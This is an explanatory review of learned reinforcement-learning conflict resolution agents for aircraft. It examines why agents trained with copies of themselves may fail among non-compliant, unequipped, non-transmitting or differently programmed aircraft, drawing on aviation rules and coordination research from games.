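# Non-cooperative and non-compliant aircraft in traffic handled by learned conflict resolution agents

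## What are learned resolution agents, and which aircraft break their assumptions?

Conflict resolution in air traffic means changing an aircraft's speed, heading or altitude so that it does not pass too close to another aircraft. Human controllers do most of this today, but over roughly the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to do it by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. A network trained this way is a learned resolution agent. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action based on what it observes.

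Most of these agents learned in simulators where one network flew every aircraft (a shared policy). In real traffic, some pilots ignore advice, some gliders carry no transmitter, some aircraft will run another company's software, and some drones can stop in mid-air. An agent trained only with copies of itself may or may not cope with these aircraft, and good scores in simulations with those copies don't show whether it can.

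### Three layers of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart. Strategic separation is the planning of the airspace and of each flight, such as the rule that puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound ones at even altitudes. Tactical separation happens in the air, when a controller tells an aircraft to slow down or turn. Near small airports without a tower, pilots keep themselves apart by looking out of the window. Collision avoidance is for the last minute, and is deliberately independent of the other two layers so that it still works after planners, controllers and pilots have made mistakes.

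Airliners use TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, for collision avoidance. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if they come too close too soon, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as "climb" or "level off". According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the RA comes between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, with shorter warnings at low altitude. Two aircraft with TCAS exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, gives airliners much the same instructions, but its designers computed the choices in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. Like learned resolution agents, ACAS X is a product of optimisation, but it is not a neural network that learned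 by trial and error in simulated traffic.

Learned resolution agents mostly handle tactical separation. In the NASA report *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025), tactical separation for drone traffic starts three minutes before a predicted near-collision, a "detect and avoid" function takes over at one minute, and onboard collision avoidance comes last. Katz and colleagues report that recent studies found speed-change advisories to be of limited benefit at collision avoidance range but possibly more useful further out. Several learned agents can change only speed, so they need the extra time that tactical separation allows.

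An airliner with a learned agent would presumably still have TCAS as a backup, which would limit the damage when the agent misjudges an intruder (the standard term for any aircraft that the *ownship*, the aircraft making the decision, must avoid). But TCAS can help only if the intruder carries a transponder for it to interrogate, and some of the aircraft that give learned agents trouble do not.

### How studies count failures

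A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the distance that the tactical layer has to maintain. This distance depends on the airspace; the first agent described below has to maintain 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres). "Well clear" is a looser standard, under which pilots judge by eye how far to stay from other traffic so that no hazard arises. Designers of detect-and-avoid systems have to define it numerically so that a machine can apply it.

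A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a pass within a much smaller distance, close enough that avoiding a collision was partly luck. A common threshold is 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, but thresholds differ between studies, and a count of NMACs means little without them. A horizontal separation standard of 3 nautical miles is about 36 times the 500-foot threshold. An agent can therefore lose separation many times without a single NMAC, and a paper that reports only one of the two counts gives an incomplete account of the agent's safety.

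Collision avoidance research usually summarises a system by its risk ratio, over one fixed set of encounters:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the system has no net effect, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more near-collisions than it prevents. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carries it, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 0.125.

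Because the ratio is an average, it can hide NMACs that the system causes. Suppose that 100 encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 20 do with it. The ratio is 0.2 even if 5 of those 20 would have been safe had the system not intervened. The ratio also depends on the encounters used to calculate it, including how the intruders behave. If every intruder in the set manoeuvres helpfully, the ratio doesn't measure how well the system handles intruders that don't.

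### A typical agent

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained an agent typical of the field. They used BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from TU Delft. Every aircraft is an Airbus A320 that must stay on its route, and the routes cross one another. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft slows down, holds its speed or speeds up.

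For its own aircraft, the network takes as input the distance left to fly, speed, acceleration, a route label and the required separation. For each intruder, it takes the same values except the required separation, plus the distance between the two aircraft and each one's distance from the point where their routes cross. The input excludes aircraft on routes that do not conflict with its own, and aircraft on a crossing route that have already reached the intersection. Brittain and colleagues assume that the intruder data arrive by something like ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), with which an aircraft regularly broadcasts its own position and motion. This assumption is slightly generous, since the route label and distance left to fly depend on where the intruder intends to go.

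The number of intruders changes all the time, while a neural network normally wants an input of fixed length. An attention layer solves this. If $s$ stands for the processed data about the ownship and $h_i$ for those about intruder $i$, the layer gives each intruder the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s^\top W h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s^\top W h_j)}$$

and the network then works with the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$. Training sets the matrix $W$. In plain words, the network learns which neighbours deserve attention, and it learns this from neighbours that behave as it does.

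The reward is mostly penalties. An aircraft loses 1 point at any step where its closest intruder is within 3 nautical miles. Between 3 and 10 nautical miles, the design calls for a small penalty that shrinks with distance. Each change of speed subtracts 0.001, to discourage unnecessary changes. Only the two aircraft in a conflict receive the penalty for it, so both have an incentive to resolve it.

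Training ran for 100,000 episodes, with 30 simulations in parallel. Each aircraft received a copy of the same network when it entered the sector, used it until it left, and contributed its experience to the next update of the shared weights. Researchers call this centralised learning with decentralised execution. Once training is over, each aircraft decides alone. Brittain and colleagues built in no negotiation procedure and left the agents to learn one by training with each other.

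In 200 fresh episodes for each of three sectors, with 30 aircraft per episode, an average of 29.99, 30 and 30 aircraft got through without a loss of separation, compared with 17.77, 10.36 and 17.45 under random actions. The near-perfect score held when the researchers varied the traffic from 10 to 100 aircraft without retraining. But every aircraft in those tests ran the same network, so the results are not evidence for or against how well one aircraft running it would do among aircraft that don't.

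Later work has added actions but kept the same set-up. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) trained an agent for air taxis that fly over New York City between 29 landing sites, in lanes at five altitudes from 400 to 1,600 feet. The agent chooses an action every 4 seconds and can also climb or descend. The traffic includes two aircraft types, a helicopter and a stand-in for an electric air taxi, so it is slightly less uniform than a sector of only A320s. The largest penalty is for NMACs, defined by the 500-foot and 100-foot thresholds given above.

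The 2023 agent also takes as input each intruder's last action and next five waypoints. This information is useful and easy to share within one fleet. An aircraft from outside the fleet may have no such action to report and no reason to share its waypoints, which leaves part of the input empty or wrong. The study compares traffic in which every aircraft has an agent with an "unequipped" baseline in which none does and all follow their flight plans. This comparison does not cover mixed equipage, where some aircraft carry a system and others carry a different one or none.

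### Four aircraft that break the assumption

Here, an agent "expects" something of an intruder if it was true in every training episode, so the network never had to learn to handle its absence. At least four kinds of aircraft break these expectations.

A non-compliant aircraft has the system and receives its advice, but the pilot ignores the advice, follows it late or does the opposite. Airline pilots do not always follow TCAS either. Non-compliance is hard to detect because the aircraft's broadcasts match those of any other equipped aircraft until it fails to slow down when advised, and even then a gentle deceleration is hard to tell from none. At a cruising speed of 450 knots, an aircraft covers 1.5 nautical miles in the 12 seconds between decisions, which is half the separation that the 2020 agent has to protect. Agents that read the intruder's last action can also be misled if that field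 records what the intruder's network chose rather than what the pilot flew, because the intruder then appears to be complying.

An unequipped aircraft has no resolution system. It may still transmit its position, and in one respect it is the easiest intruder to predict, because it continues along its route. But an agent trained in a shared-policy simulator has never encountered a neighbour that always does this. If the unequipped aircraft transmits nothing, it is missing from the agent's input, so the agent makes no prediction about it at all. Better training on the behaviour of other aircraft cannot fix this, but a sensor such as radar or a camera might.

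An intruder running a different algorithm does take part in resolving the conflict, perhaps very competently, but the two algorithms may be incompatible. For example, one policy might have the aircraft nearer to a crossing speed up and the other slow down, while a second policy does the reverse. Each is safe when both aircraft use it. If each aircraft uses a different policy, both slow down or both speed up, and they still arrive together. The actions may also differ in type. The NASA agent of Yarramreddy and colleagues only changes heading, whereas the aircraft in the 2020 simulations never left their routes. The 2020 agent also lacks altitude as an input, so it would have hardly any way to detect that an intruder had begun to climb on a TCAS advisory.

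Uncrewed aircraft move differently from airliners, whether or not they also make decisions differently. A quadrotor can stop at an intersection, unlike an A320, and Katz and colleagues note that such aircraft have a greater ability to change speed or hover than conventional fixed-wing ones. Their climbs and descents can be more limited, however. The versions of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft command gentler climbs and descents than the airliner version and compensate with turns. An agent that trained on airliners has therefore seen neither the drone's slowest speeds nor its usual avoidance manoeuvres. This would be true even if the drone ran a copy of the agent's network, because the same command to slow down produces a different path in a different aircraft.

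| Intruder | What the agent can see | What it wrongly expects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | Position and motion, as for any equipped aircraft; perhaps an advised action that the pilot never flew | That the intruder will do its share, promptly and in the advised direction |
| Unequipped, transmitting | Position and motion; no resolution action, and perhaps no planned route | That the intruder will change speed or altitude when a copy of the agent would |
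| Unequipped, non-transmitting | Nothing, unless the ownship has radar, a camera or a ground feed | That no aircraft is there |
| Different algorithm | Position and motion; actions of an unfamiliar type, if any | That the intruder will choose what the agent's own policy would choose, at the same moment |
| Uncrewed, different performance | Position and motion if it transmits, otherwise nothing | That it flies within the speeds, turns and climb rates of the training aircraft |

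The categories overlap. A delivery drone that runs its maker's software and does not broadcast to crewed aircraft combines three of the problems, so a test against any one of them would leave the other two untested.

### Two meanings of "non-cooperative"

Engineers most often call such traffic "non-cooperative", but the term has two senses, so results are easy to misread. In surveillance, it means an aircraft that does not help others detect it. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice about drone rules, uses it this way, for aircraft that are not actively broadcasting their location. In conflict resolution, a non-cooperative aircraft is one that does not help resolve the conflict. The intended sense is not always clear in the literature. Brittain and colleagues, for instance, credit an earlier algorithm with preventing losses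 of separation for "cooperative and non-cooperative" drones without defining the term.

Whether an aircraft transmits and whether it helps resolve a conflict are separate properties. An airliner whose pilot disregards an advisory still transmits but does nothing to resolve the conflict. A glider pilot with no transponder who sees the ownship and turns away resolves the conflict while remaining electronically invisible. It is clearer to call electronically invisible aircraft "non-transmitting" and keep "non-cooperative" for aircraft that take no part in the resolution.

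Even whether an aircraft counts as "non-transmitting" depends on the system used to detect it. TCAS interrogates transponders, and FAA guidance describes how it responds to each kind of intruder. It issues a resolution advisory (RA) only when the intruder reports its altitude. If the intruder's transponder does not report altitude, TCAS gives at most a traffic alert, which is a warning without an instruction, and above 15,500 feet it does not give one. If the intruder has no working transponder, TCAS issues no RA, although some ACAS X installations can give a traffic alert if the aircraft broadcasts ADS-B on the right frequency. TCAS can detect an aircraft that has a transponder but no ADS-B, but a learned agent that relies on ADS-B cannot do so without another source of data.

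### Who may fly unseen, and who must give way

Silent aircraft are often legal. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list where US rules require ADS-B Out, the transmitting half of the system. The main places are Class A airspace, which begins at 18,000 feet, Class B and C airspace around busier airports, a ring of 30 nautical miles around certain major airports, and most other controlled airspace from 10,000 feet up. Aircraft that stay out of all of these need not transmit. The transponder rules cover largely the same airspace. An exemption quoted in an FAA letter also lets balloons, gliders and aircraft that have never had a certified electrical system fly inside the 30-mile ring without this equipment, under conditions that include staying out of Class B and C airspace. The ADS-B rule doesn't require aircraft to receive broadcasts, so the pilot of an aircraft that is transmitting may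 have no display that would show the ownship.

This leaves a good deal of low-altitude sky where an agent cannot count on receiving broadcasts from nearby aircraft, and the FAA wants drones to fly there routinely beyond their operators' sight. Its proposed rule for these flights, known as Part 108 and published on August 7, 2025, would change who gives way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast currently have right of way over drones but would keep it only in set places, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). AOPA also points out that the existing order of priority is based on how well each kind of aircraft can manoeuvre. The proposal would base it largely on which aircraft are broadcasting.

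Under the FAA's plan, as restated in January 2026, a Part 108 drone would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. It would lose that priority in Class B or C airspace, over areas in the highest class of population density, when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or when the crewed aircraft broadcasts by ADS-B or an approved alternative device. A crop-spraying pilot with no transmitter, working over open country, would therefore have to see a passing drone and yield to it. General Aviation News (2025) reported an analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, a pilots' group, which said that the drones would not transmit ADS-B and that their traffic management service would separate them only from each other.

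Such a drone is non-transmitting by design, so a learned agent on a crewed aircraft would receive no signal from it. An agent on the drone likewise cannot detect a silent crewed aircraft unless the drone carries its own sensors, and the proposal would require it to detect such aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most populous areas. Elsewhere, the crewed aircraft's pilot would be legally required to yield but may not know the drone is there. An agent that treated this right of way as a prediction that the pilot will yield would repeat the mistake of assuming that neighbouring aircraft cooperate.

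None of this is in force yet. More than half of some 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way change, and many commenters raised practical objections to making crewed aircraft yield. The FAA had earlier considered requiring ADS-B on crewed flights below 500 feet but dropped the idea because of its cost and burden. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days, mainly to ask about cheaper transmitters. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final text has been under White House review since July 10, 2026, and had not yet been published. The statutory deadline is December 7. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said at an industry event that the public version is "very much what's coming", so the text may not change much.

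If he is right, an odd feature of the proposal could become law. A draft comment by the association of US agricultural pilots (NAAA, 2026) discusses the zones that the proposal calls shielded areas. There, the drone would have no duty to yield, while a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position would keep its right of way. NAAA reads this to mean that neither aircraft would expect to give way to the other.

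## Why does an agent trained with copies of itself come to rely on their response?

In a simulator, an agent learns the value of an action from its outcome, which depends partly on physics and partly on what the other aircraft do in the same few seconds. When those aircraft all run the agent's own network, their responses are as regular in its experience as the laws of motion, and the training algorithm does not distinguish between them.

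### The other aircraft as part of the environment

The usual formal model is a Markov game, in which several agents act at once and the next state depends only on the current state and their actions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two-player cooperative version as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a shared reward, a distribution of starting states and a time limit. For two aircraft, the state $s$ holds their positions and speeds, $a$ is the ownship's action and $b$ is the intruder's. The transition function $P(s'|s,a,b)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The simulator's physics determine these probabilities, which stay the same whoever is flying either aircraft.

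The ownship controls only $a$. If the intruder follows a policy $\pi$ that picks $b$ with probability $\pi(b|s)$, the transitions that the ownship experiences are

$$P_\pi(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b)$$

The intruder's policy is now inside the ownship's environment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this on purpose: they put a model of a human player into a cooking game and treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, which turned a two-player problem into a one-player problem. A shared-policy simulator does the same, except that the agent's own policy takes the place of the human model. (With 30 aircraft, $b$ becomes the list of everyone else's actions, and each aircraft sees only part of the state, but the argument is the same.)

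Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action, meaning the reward that the agent can expect from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b|s)\Big[R(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $V_\pi(s')$ is the value of the next state if both aircraft keep to their policies. The intruder's policy enters twice, once as the weights on $b$ and again inside $V_\pi$, which covers every later decision. If the intruder behaves differently, both parts are wrong. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it keeps choosing the actions that were best against $\pi$.

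Small differences also accumulate. Suppose a stranger's action differs from a copy's in one decision out of ten, independently each time. At one decision every 12 seconds, there are 15 decisions in three minutes, and the chance that the stranger matches the copy in all of them is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. Many mismatches would be harmless, and which ones matter depends on the geometry of the encounter.

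### A worked example: two drones at a merge

Two drones fly at 20 m/s at the same altitude towards a point where their routes merge. Each is 2 km away from it, so they will arrive together unless one of them changes speed. Each can speed up to 21 m/s, hold 20 or slow to 19. When the faster drone (speed $v_1$) arrives, the slower one (speed $v_2$) still has to fly

$$2000\left(1 - \frac{v_2}{v_1}\right) \text{ metres}$$

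For routes that join at a moderate angle, this gap is close to the smallest distance between the two drones. The nine combinations give these gaps:

| | Intruder speeds up to 21 m/s | Intruder holds 20 m/s | Intruder slows to 19 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownship speeds up to 21 m/s** | 0 m | 95 m | 190 m |
| **Ownship holds 20 m/s** | 95 m | 0 m | 100 m |
| **Ownship slows to 19 m/s** | 190 m | 100 m | 0 m |

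If the ownship speeds up and the intruder slows down, they pass a comfortable 190 m apart. If the intruder holds its speed instead, the gap is 95 m, which counts as an NMAC under a 100 m threshold. If both speed up, they collide. All three results would be the same with the 500-foot (152 m) threshold in the 2023 air taxi study by Brittain and colleagues.

Suppose the penalty for an NMAC is 1 point, and in training the copy slowed down in 98% of such encounters and sped up in the other 2%. The learned value of speeding up is then −0.02. Against an intruder that always holds its speed, the true value is −1, but the network still chooses actions as if speeding up were worth −0.02.

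The ownship could have solved this conflict alone. At 22 m/s it would arrive 182 m ahead of an intruder that holds 20 m/s, and at 18 m/s it would be 200 m behind when the intruder arrives. But an agent trained with copies of itself has no reason to learn such a large change. A change of 1 m/s is enough when the copy changes by 1 m/s in the other direction, and the reward discourages any further manoeuvring, so the agent has learned to provide about half of the separation.

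The agent decides again every few seconds, so it could in principle react when the intruder fails to slow down. After 30 seconds, the ownship would need to fly at about 22.6 m/s to restore the 190 m gap. After 65 seconds, it would need 24.9 m/s, which it may not be able to reach. Training only with intruders that slow down also rarely produces cases where the intruder is still flying at 20 m/s after 30 seconds, so the network's output in such a case is an extrapolation.

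### How identical agents come to act differently

The good outcomes in the merge example require one drone to speed up and the other to slow down. But the drones run copies of the same network, which produce the same output when given the same input. If both drones received identical inputs and always took the action with the highest score, they would both speed up or both slow down, and collide.

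In practice, the two aircraft have different inputs, including different route labels. The 2020 agent of Brittain and colleagues takes in both aircraft's distances to the intersection, and the two values swap places when the other aircraft is the ownship. The aircraft slightly closer to the intersection can therefore learn to go first while the other learns to yield.

Random choices can break the remaining ties. The 2020 network outputs a probability for each action, and Brittain and colleagues point out that such random policies help when agents cannot communicate. Suppose the two drones each pick 19 or 21 m/s at random and, if they match, pick again 12 seconds later. They match half the time. If they are still tied at 48 seconds, about 1,040 m remain before the merge, and a speed difference that starts there produces a gap of only 99 m. One of the first four draws therefore has to break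 the tie, but all four match in one case out of 16. TCAS and ACAS X instead have the aircraft with the lower transponder address choose first.

Training tends to replace chance with a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) restates the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it.

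A convention can start from a small bias in the network's random initial weights. Suppose the two drones differ only in their route labels, A and B, and the initial weights make the drone on route A speed up in 55% of ties. The drone on route B then avoids a clash 55% of the time if it slows down and 45% of the time if it speeds up, so training pushes it towards slowing down. This increases the average reward the drone on route A gets for speeding up, which raises the 55% further. If the initial figure had been 45%, the same process would have led to the opposite rule. Both rules get a perfect score among copies, so the score doesn't show which one the network has learned.

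Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, and if they choose at random, they score only 0.1 on average. Hu and colleagues then cut the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Agents that have not trained together should pull this lever because it is the only one that stands out, and choosing at random among the other nine would give them an average of only 0.11. Self-play, in which an agent trains only with itself, never settles on the 0.9 lever because a pair that trains together can always get 1.

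In the merge, "the nearer drone goes first" is something like the 0.9 lever. It uses a fact that both drones can observe, so two manufacturers might arrive at it separately. "Route A goes first" is more like one of the other nine levers, because it is an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. Hu and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms that have to interact in new traffic situations every day.

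Another game resembles the merge more closely. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players have to cross a bridge with room for one. Their strategies come from language models rather than learned resolution agents, but the problem is the same. GPT 5.2's strategy is never to enter while the other player is on the bridge and, if both enter at once, to back off at random until one gets ahead. Grok 4.1 Fast also found a way to assign the roles, but the two strategies were incompatible.

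### What a team reward adds

Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why a partner's unexpected move hurts more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive tree, the agent prepares for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses the branch where a good partner would bring them both 8 points. The human makes a mistake there too, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. Avoiding a collision is a cooperative problem, since neither aircraft gains from the other's error.

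How far an agent relies on its partner also depends on who receives the reward. The cooperative games of Hu, Carroll and Zhang give every player the same reward. Training therefore favors the joint plan with the highest total reward, which may leave one aircraft's safety entirely to another. In the merge, suppose the reward function subtracts a fixed penalty for each speed change, whatever its size. The team then loses less reward if the intruder alone slows to 18 m/s than if both drones change speed by 1 m/s. The ownship learns to hold its speed, and it is safe only as long as the intruder gives way.

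The 2020 agent is a milder case, because its reward penalizes only the two aircraft in a conflict and penalizes each aircraft for its own speed changes. Neither aircraft benefits from always giving way, though one may still end up in that role. But Brittain and colleagues chose a shared network because it improves the joint expected return of the whole sector, so a local penalty weakens the effect of a team reward without removing it. This is an inference from the form of the rewards, and measuring the size of the effect in traffic would require comparing agents trained with local and team rewards.

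### A moving target that comes to rest

During training, each update to $\pi$ also changes $P_\pi$, so the agent's own learning changes the environment it is learning about. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Brittain and colleagues describe how it undermines independent Q-learning, an older method in which each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. When one agent changes, what the others should do changes too, and learning often fails to converge.

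Their remedy was the shared network, since all aircraft then fly with its current version. The training algorithm, PPO, also removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than about 20% in one update, so the neighbours' behaviour also changes slowly. The 2023 agent instead learns from a store of up to 8 million past transitions, some of which involve neighbours that flew with earlier versions of the network. This gives it a little variety, but all the neighbours still fly with some version of its own network.

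If training succeeds, it converges to a policy that is a good response to itself. Learning is then stable, but the dependence on $\pi$ is complete, because every value in the network is fitted to neighbours that have adapted to this network as it has adapted to them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes how pairing such a policy with a new partner leads to situations that training did not optimise for, so coordination can fail. A stable learning curve therefore shows only that the copies have adapted to each other, and is little evidence of how the policy will perform with unfamiliar aircraft.

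### Intruders that hold their course, and intruders that move at random

Some agents are trained without copies of themselves. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent among about 36 intruders on 12 crossing airways. The intruders fly at 800 km/h on a fixed heading and never react, so in the formula above, $\pi(b|s)$ is 1 for "hold" and 0 for everything else. Every 30 seconds, the agent picks one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and flight level, using a diffusion model (a network that generates its choice by removing noise in steps).

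An agent trained with intruders that keep to their routes has to provide all of the separation itself. In the merge example, it would have learned to fly at 22 or 18 m/s, and an unequipped drone that keeps to its route would behave just as the intruders did in training. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 94.1% in their densest traffic and about 59% fewer NMACs than the next-best method, counting an NMAC when two aircraft at the same flight level come within 0.2 km. Those figures hold for intruders that fly straight. At 800 km/h an aircraft covers 6.7 km in 30 seconds, so an intruder that turned by just 5 degrees would be almost 0.6 km to the side of its expected position at the agent's next decision, nearly three times the NMAC distance.

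Two such agents could also handle each other badly, because each treats the other as an aircraft that will hold its speed and neither has had reason to learn a tie-break. In a symmetric merge, both might speed up to 22 m/s and reach the merge point at the same time.

ACAS X rests on a third assumption, that the intruder accelerates at random. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers drew these accelerations from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. On average the intruder holds its velocity, but the calculation also covers the chance that it speeds up, slows down, climbs or descends. The distribution of $b$ doesn't depend on what the ownship does, so the calculation doesn't include the intruder reacting to the ownship by getting out of the way. Where both aircraft carry a system, ACAS X adds coordination as a separate step. Because the intruder's motion is uncertain, when two aircraft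 fly level at nearly the same altitude, the best action some time before the encounter is often to wait until it becomes clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below.

Random accelerations are a poor model of an intruder with a purpose. If they are independent from one second to the next, they mostly cancel out, so the typical change in speed after 16 seconds is only 4 times the one-second change. A pilot who accelerates steadily in one direction reaches 16 times the one-second change. ACAS X can partly correct for this because it consults its table again as new surveillance data come in, but the table is based on the assumption that a sustained manoeuvre towards the ownship is very unlikely.

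None of the three assumptions covers all traffic. Training with copies teaches an agent to share the work of resolving a conflict and to break ties, which works only if the other aircraft does its part. Training with intruders that hold their course teaches it to resolve the conflict alone, and training with random ones teaches it to keep a margin. The last two are the safer starting point for an agent that will fly among unknown kinds of aircraft, because agents trained that way don't fail by relying on help that the intruder may not give.

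### What happens when self-trained agents meet strangers in games

Most of the direct evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from games. Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, make onion soup and each receive 20 points for every serving. Agents that had trained with themselves scored very well together. Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and built a model of human play from a subset of them. Paired with this model, the self-trained agents barely matched an agent that imitated people. An agent that had trained with the model did much better with it, so clumsy play by the model does not explain the self-trained agents' poor scores. The pattern was the same but weaker with real human partners.

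In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints, agents developed private codes. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand at once. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, discourages such codes by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. This helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) discuss a remaining difference of 8 points, out of a maximum of 25, between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and suspect a fundamental problem with the algorithm.

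However, private codes may not be the main cause of failure. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five kitchens and then paired them with each other, a test known as cross-play. They then repeated the experiment. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, but its episodes began from situations that had come up when different agents were paired.

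| Kitchen | Standard training: own partner | Standard training: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from unfamiliar situations, and less from clashing conventions. A partner with slightly different timing leads the agent into a state it has never seen, where it may stop doing anything useful. In Forced Coordination, training from varied starts closes nearly the whole gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers. Their conclusion is a little strong for Coordination Ring, where the score with strangers doubles but the gap is still 71 points,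 down from 118.

Both kinds of failure occur in the merge. If the intruder holds 20 m/s, the ownship faces an unfamiliar situation, and an agent that had trained on more such situations could learn to speed up further. The two aircraft follow conflicting conventions when the intruder uses the opposite tie-break, and training on a wider range of situations doesn't necessarily resolve that conflict.

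Training in a greater variety of places does not reliably prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners either. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a foraging game where two players score only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained with themselves across many layouts handled new goal positions well, but scored lower with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they got about half the score of an agent that had also trained with varied partners. Earlier work by Jha and colleagues found that varying only the kitchens in a cooking game can make a self-trained agent a better partner for humans, so the result may depend on the game. For air traffic, it is at least a reason not to assume that an agent with experience of many sectors is ready for unfamiliar aircraft.

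*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested whether agents still cooperate well when they come from different implementations of one algorithm, as they would if several companies worked from the same specification. The study used other-play in the cooperative game Yokai and compared 11 implementations, after discarding 11 others that played badly even with their own partners. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations, which is no meaningful difference. But the study covers only one game and one algorithm, and all parties had agreed on that algorithm beforehand, whereas aircraft manufacturers have made no such agreement about learned resolution agents.

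These games give only indirect evidence about aircraft. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, whereas an aircraft can often resolve a conflict by itself, as the ownship at 22 m/s does. Two aircraft are also rarely at exactly the same distance from a crossing, which provides a natural tie-breaker. On the other hand, a cook who gets stuck loses a few points and can try again, while two drones at a merge have 95 seconds. Results also varied between kitchens. Strangers did practically as well as familiar partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, apparently because those kitchens have few good strategies. An overtaking encounter on a single route may be like those kitchens, and a symmetric crossing may be more like Counter Circuit, but only tests with aircraft can show whether that is so.

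## What happens when some aircraft take no part in the resolution?

Few researchers have tested a learned resolution agent among aircraft that do nothing to resolve a conflict. The most direct test is in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its agent guides drones and air taxis through simulated city airspace that also contains intruders outside the agent's control. Some intruders are other drones and air taxis, and the rest are crewed airliners and general aviation aircraft (private and other non-airline flying).

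### A resolver on the ground

The agent runs on the ground in a traffic management service that sends instructions to the aircraft. Fremond and colleagues call this centralised, but the decisions are decentralised because one shared network decides separately for each aircraft. The network is a transformer, built from attention layers like the one in the 2020 agent of Brittain and colleagues.

Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025) describe an earlier version in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*. It used a recurrent network to read the intruders one after another. It could change an aircraft's speed or assign it a new flight level, and the aircraft otherwise kept to its flight plan. They tested it in eight conflict layouts, from a single intersection to several, and then in a ninth that covered every configuration possible in cruise.

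In the 2026 study, the service controls only some of the aircraft. When a controlled aircraft and a non-cooperative one are in conflict, the controlled aircraft must provide all of the separation. When two non-cooperative aircraft converge, the service can only keep other aircraft out of their way.

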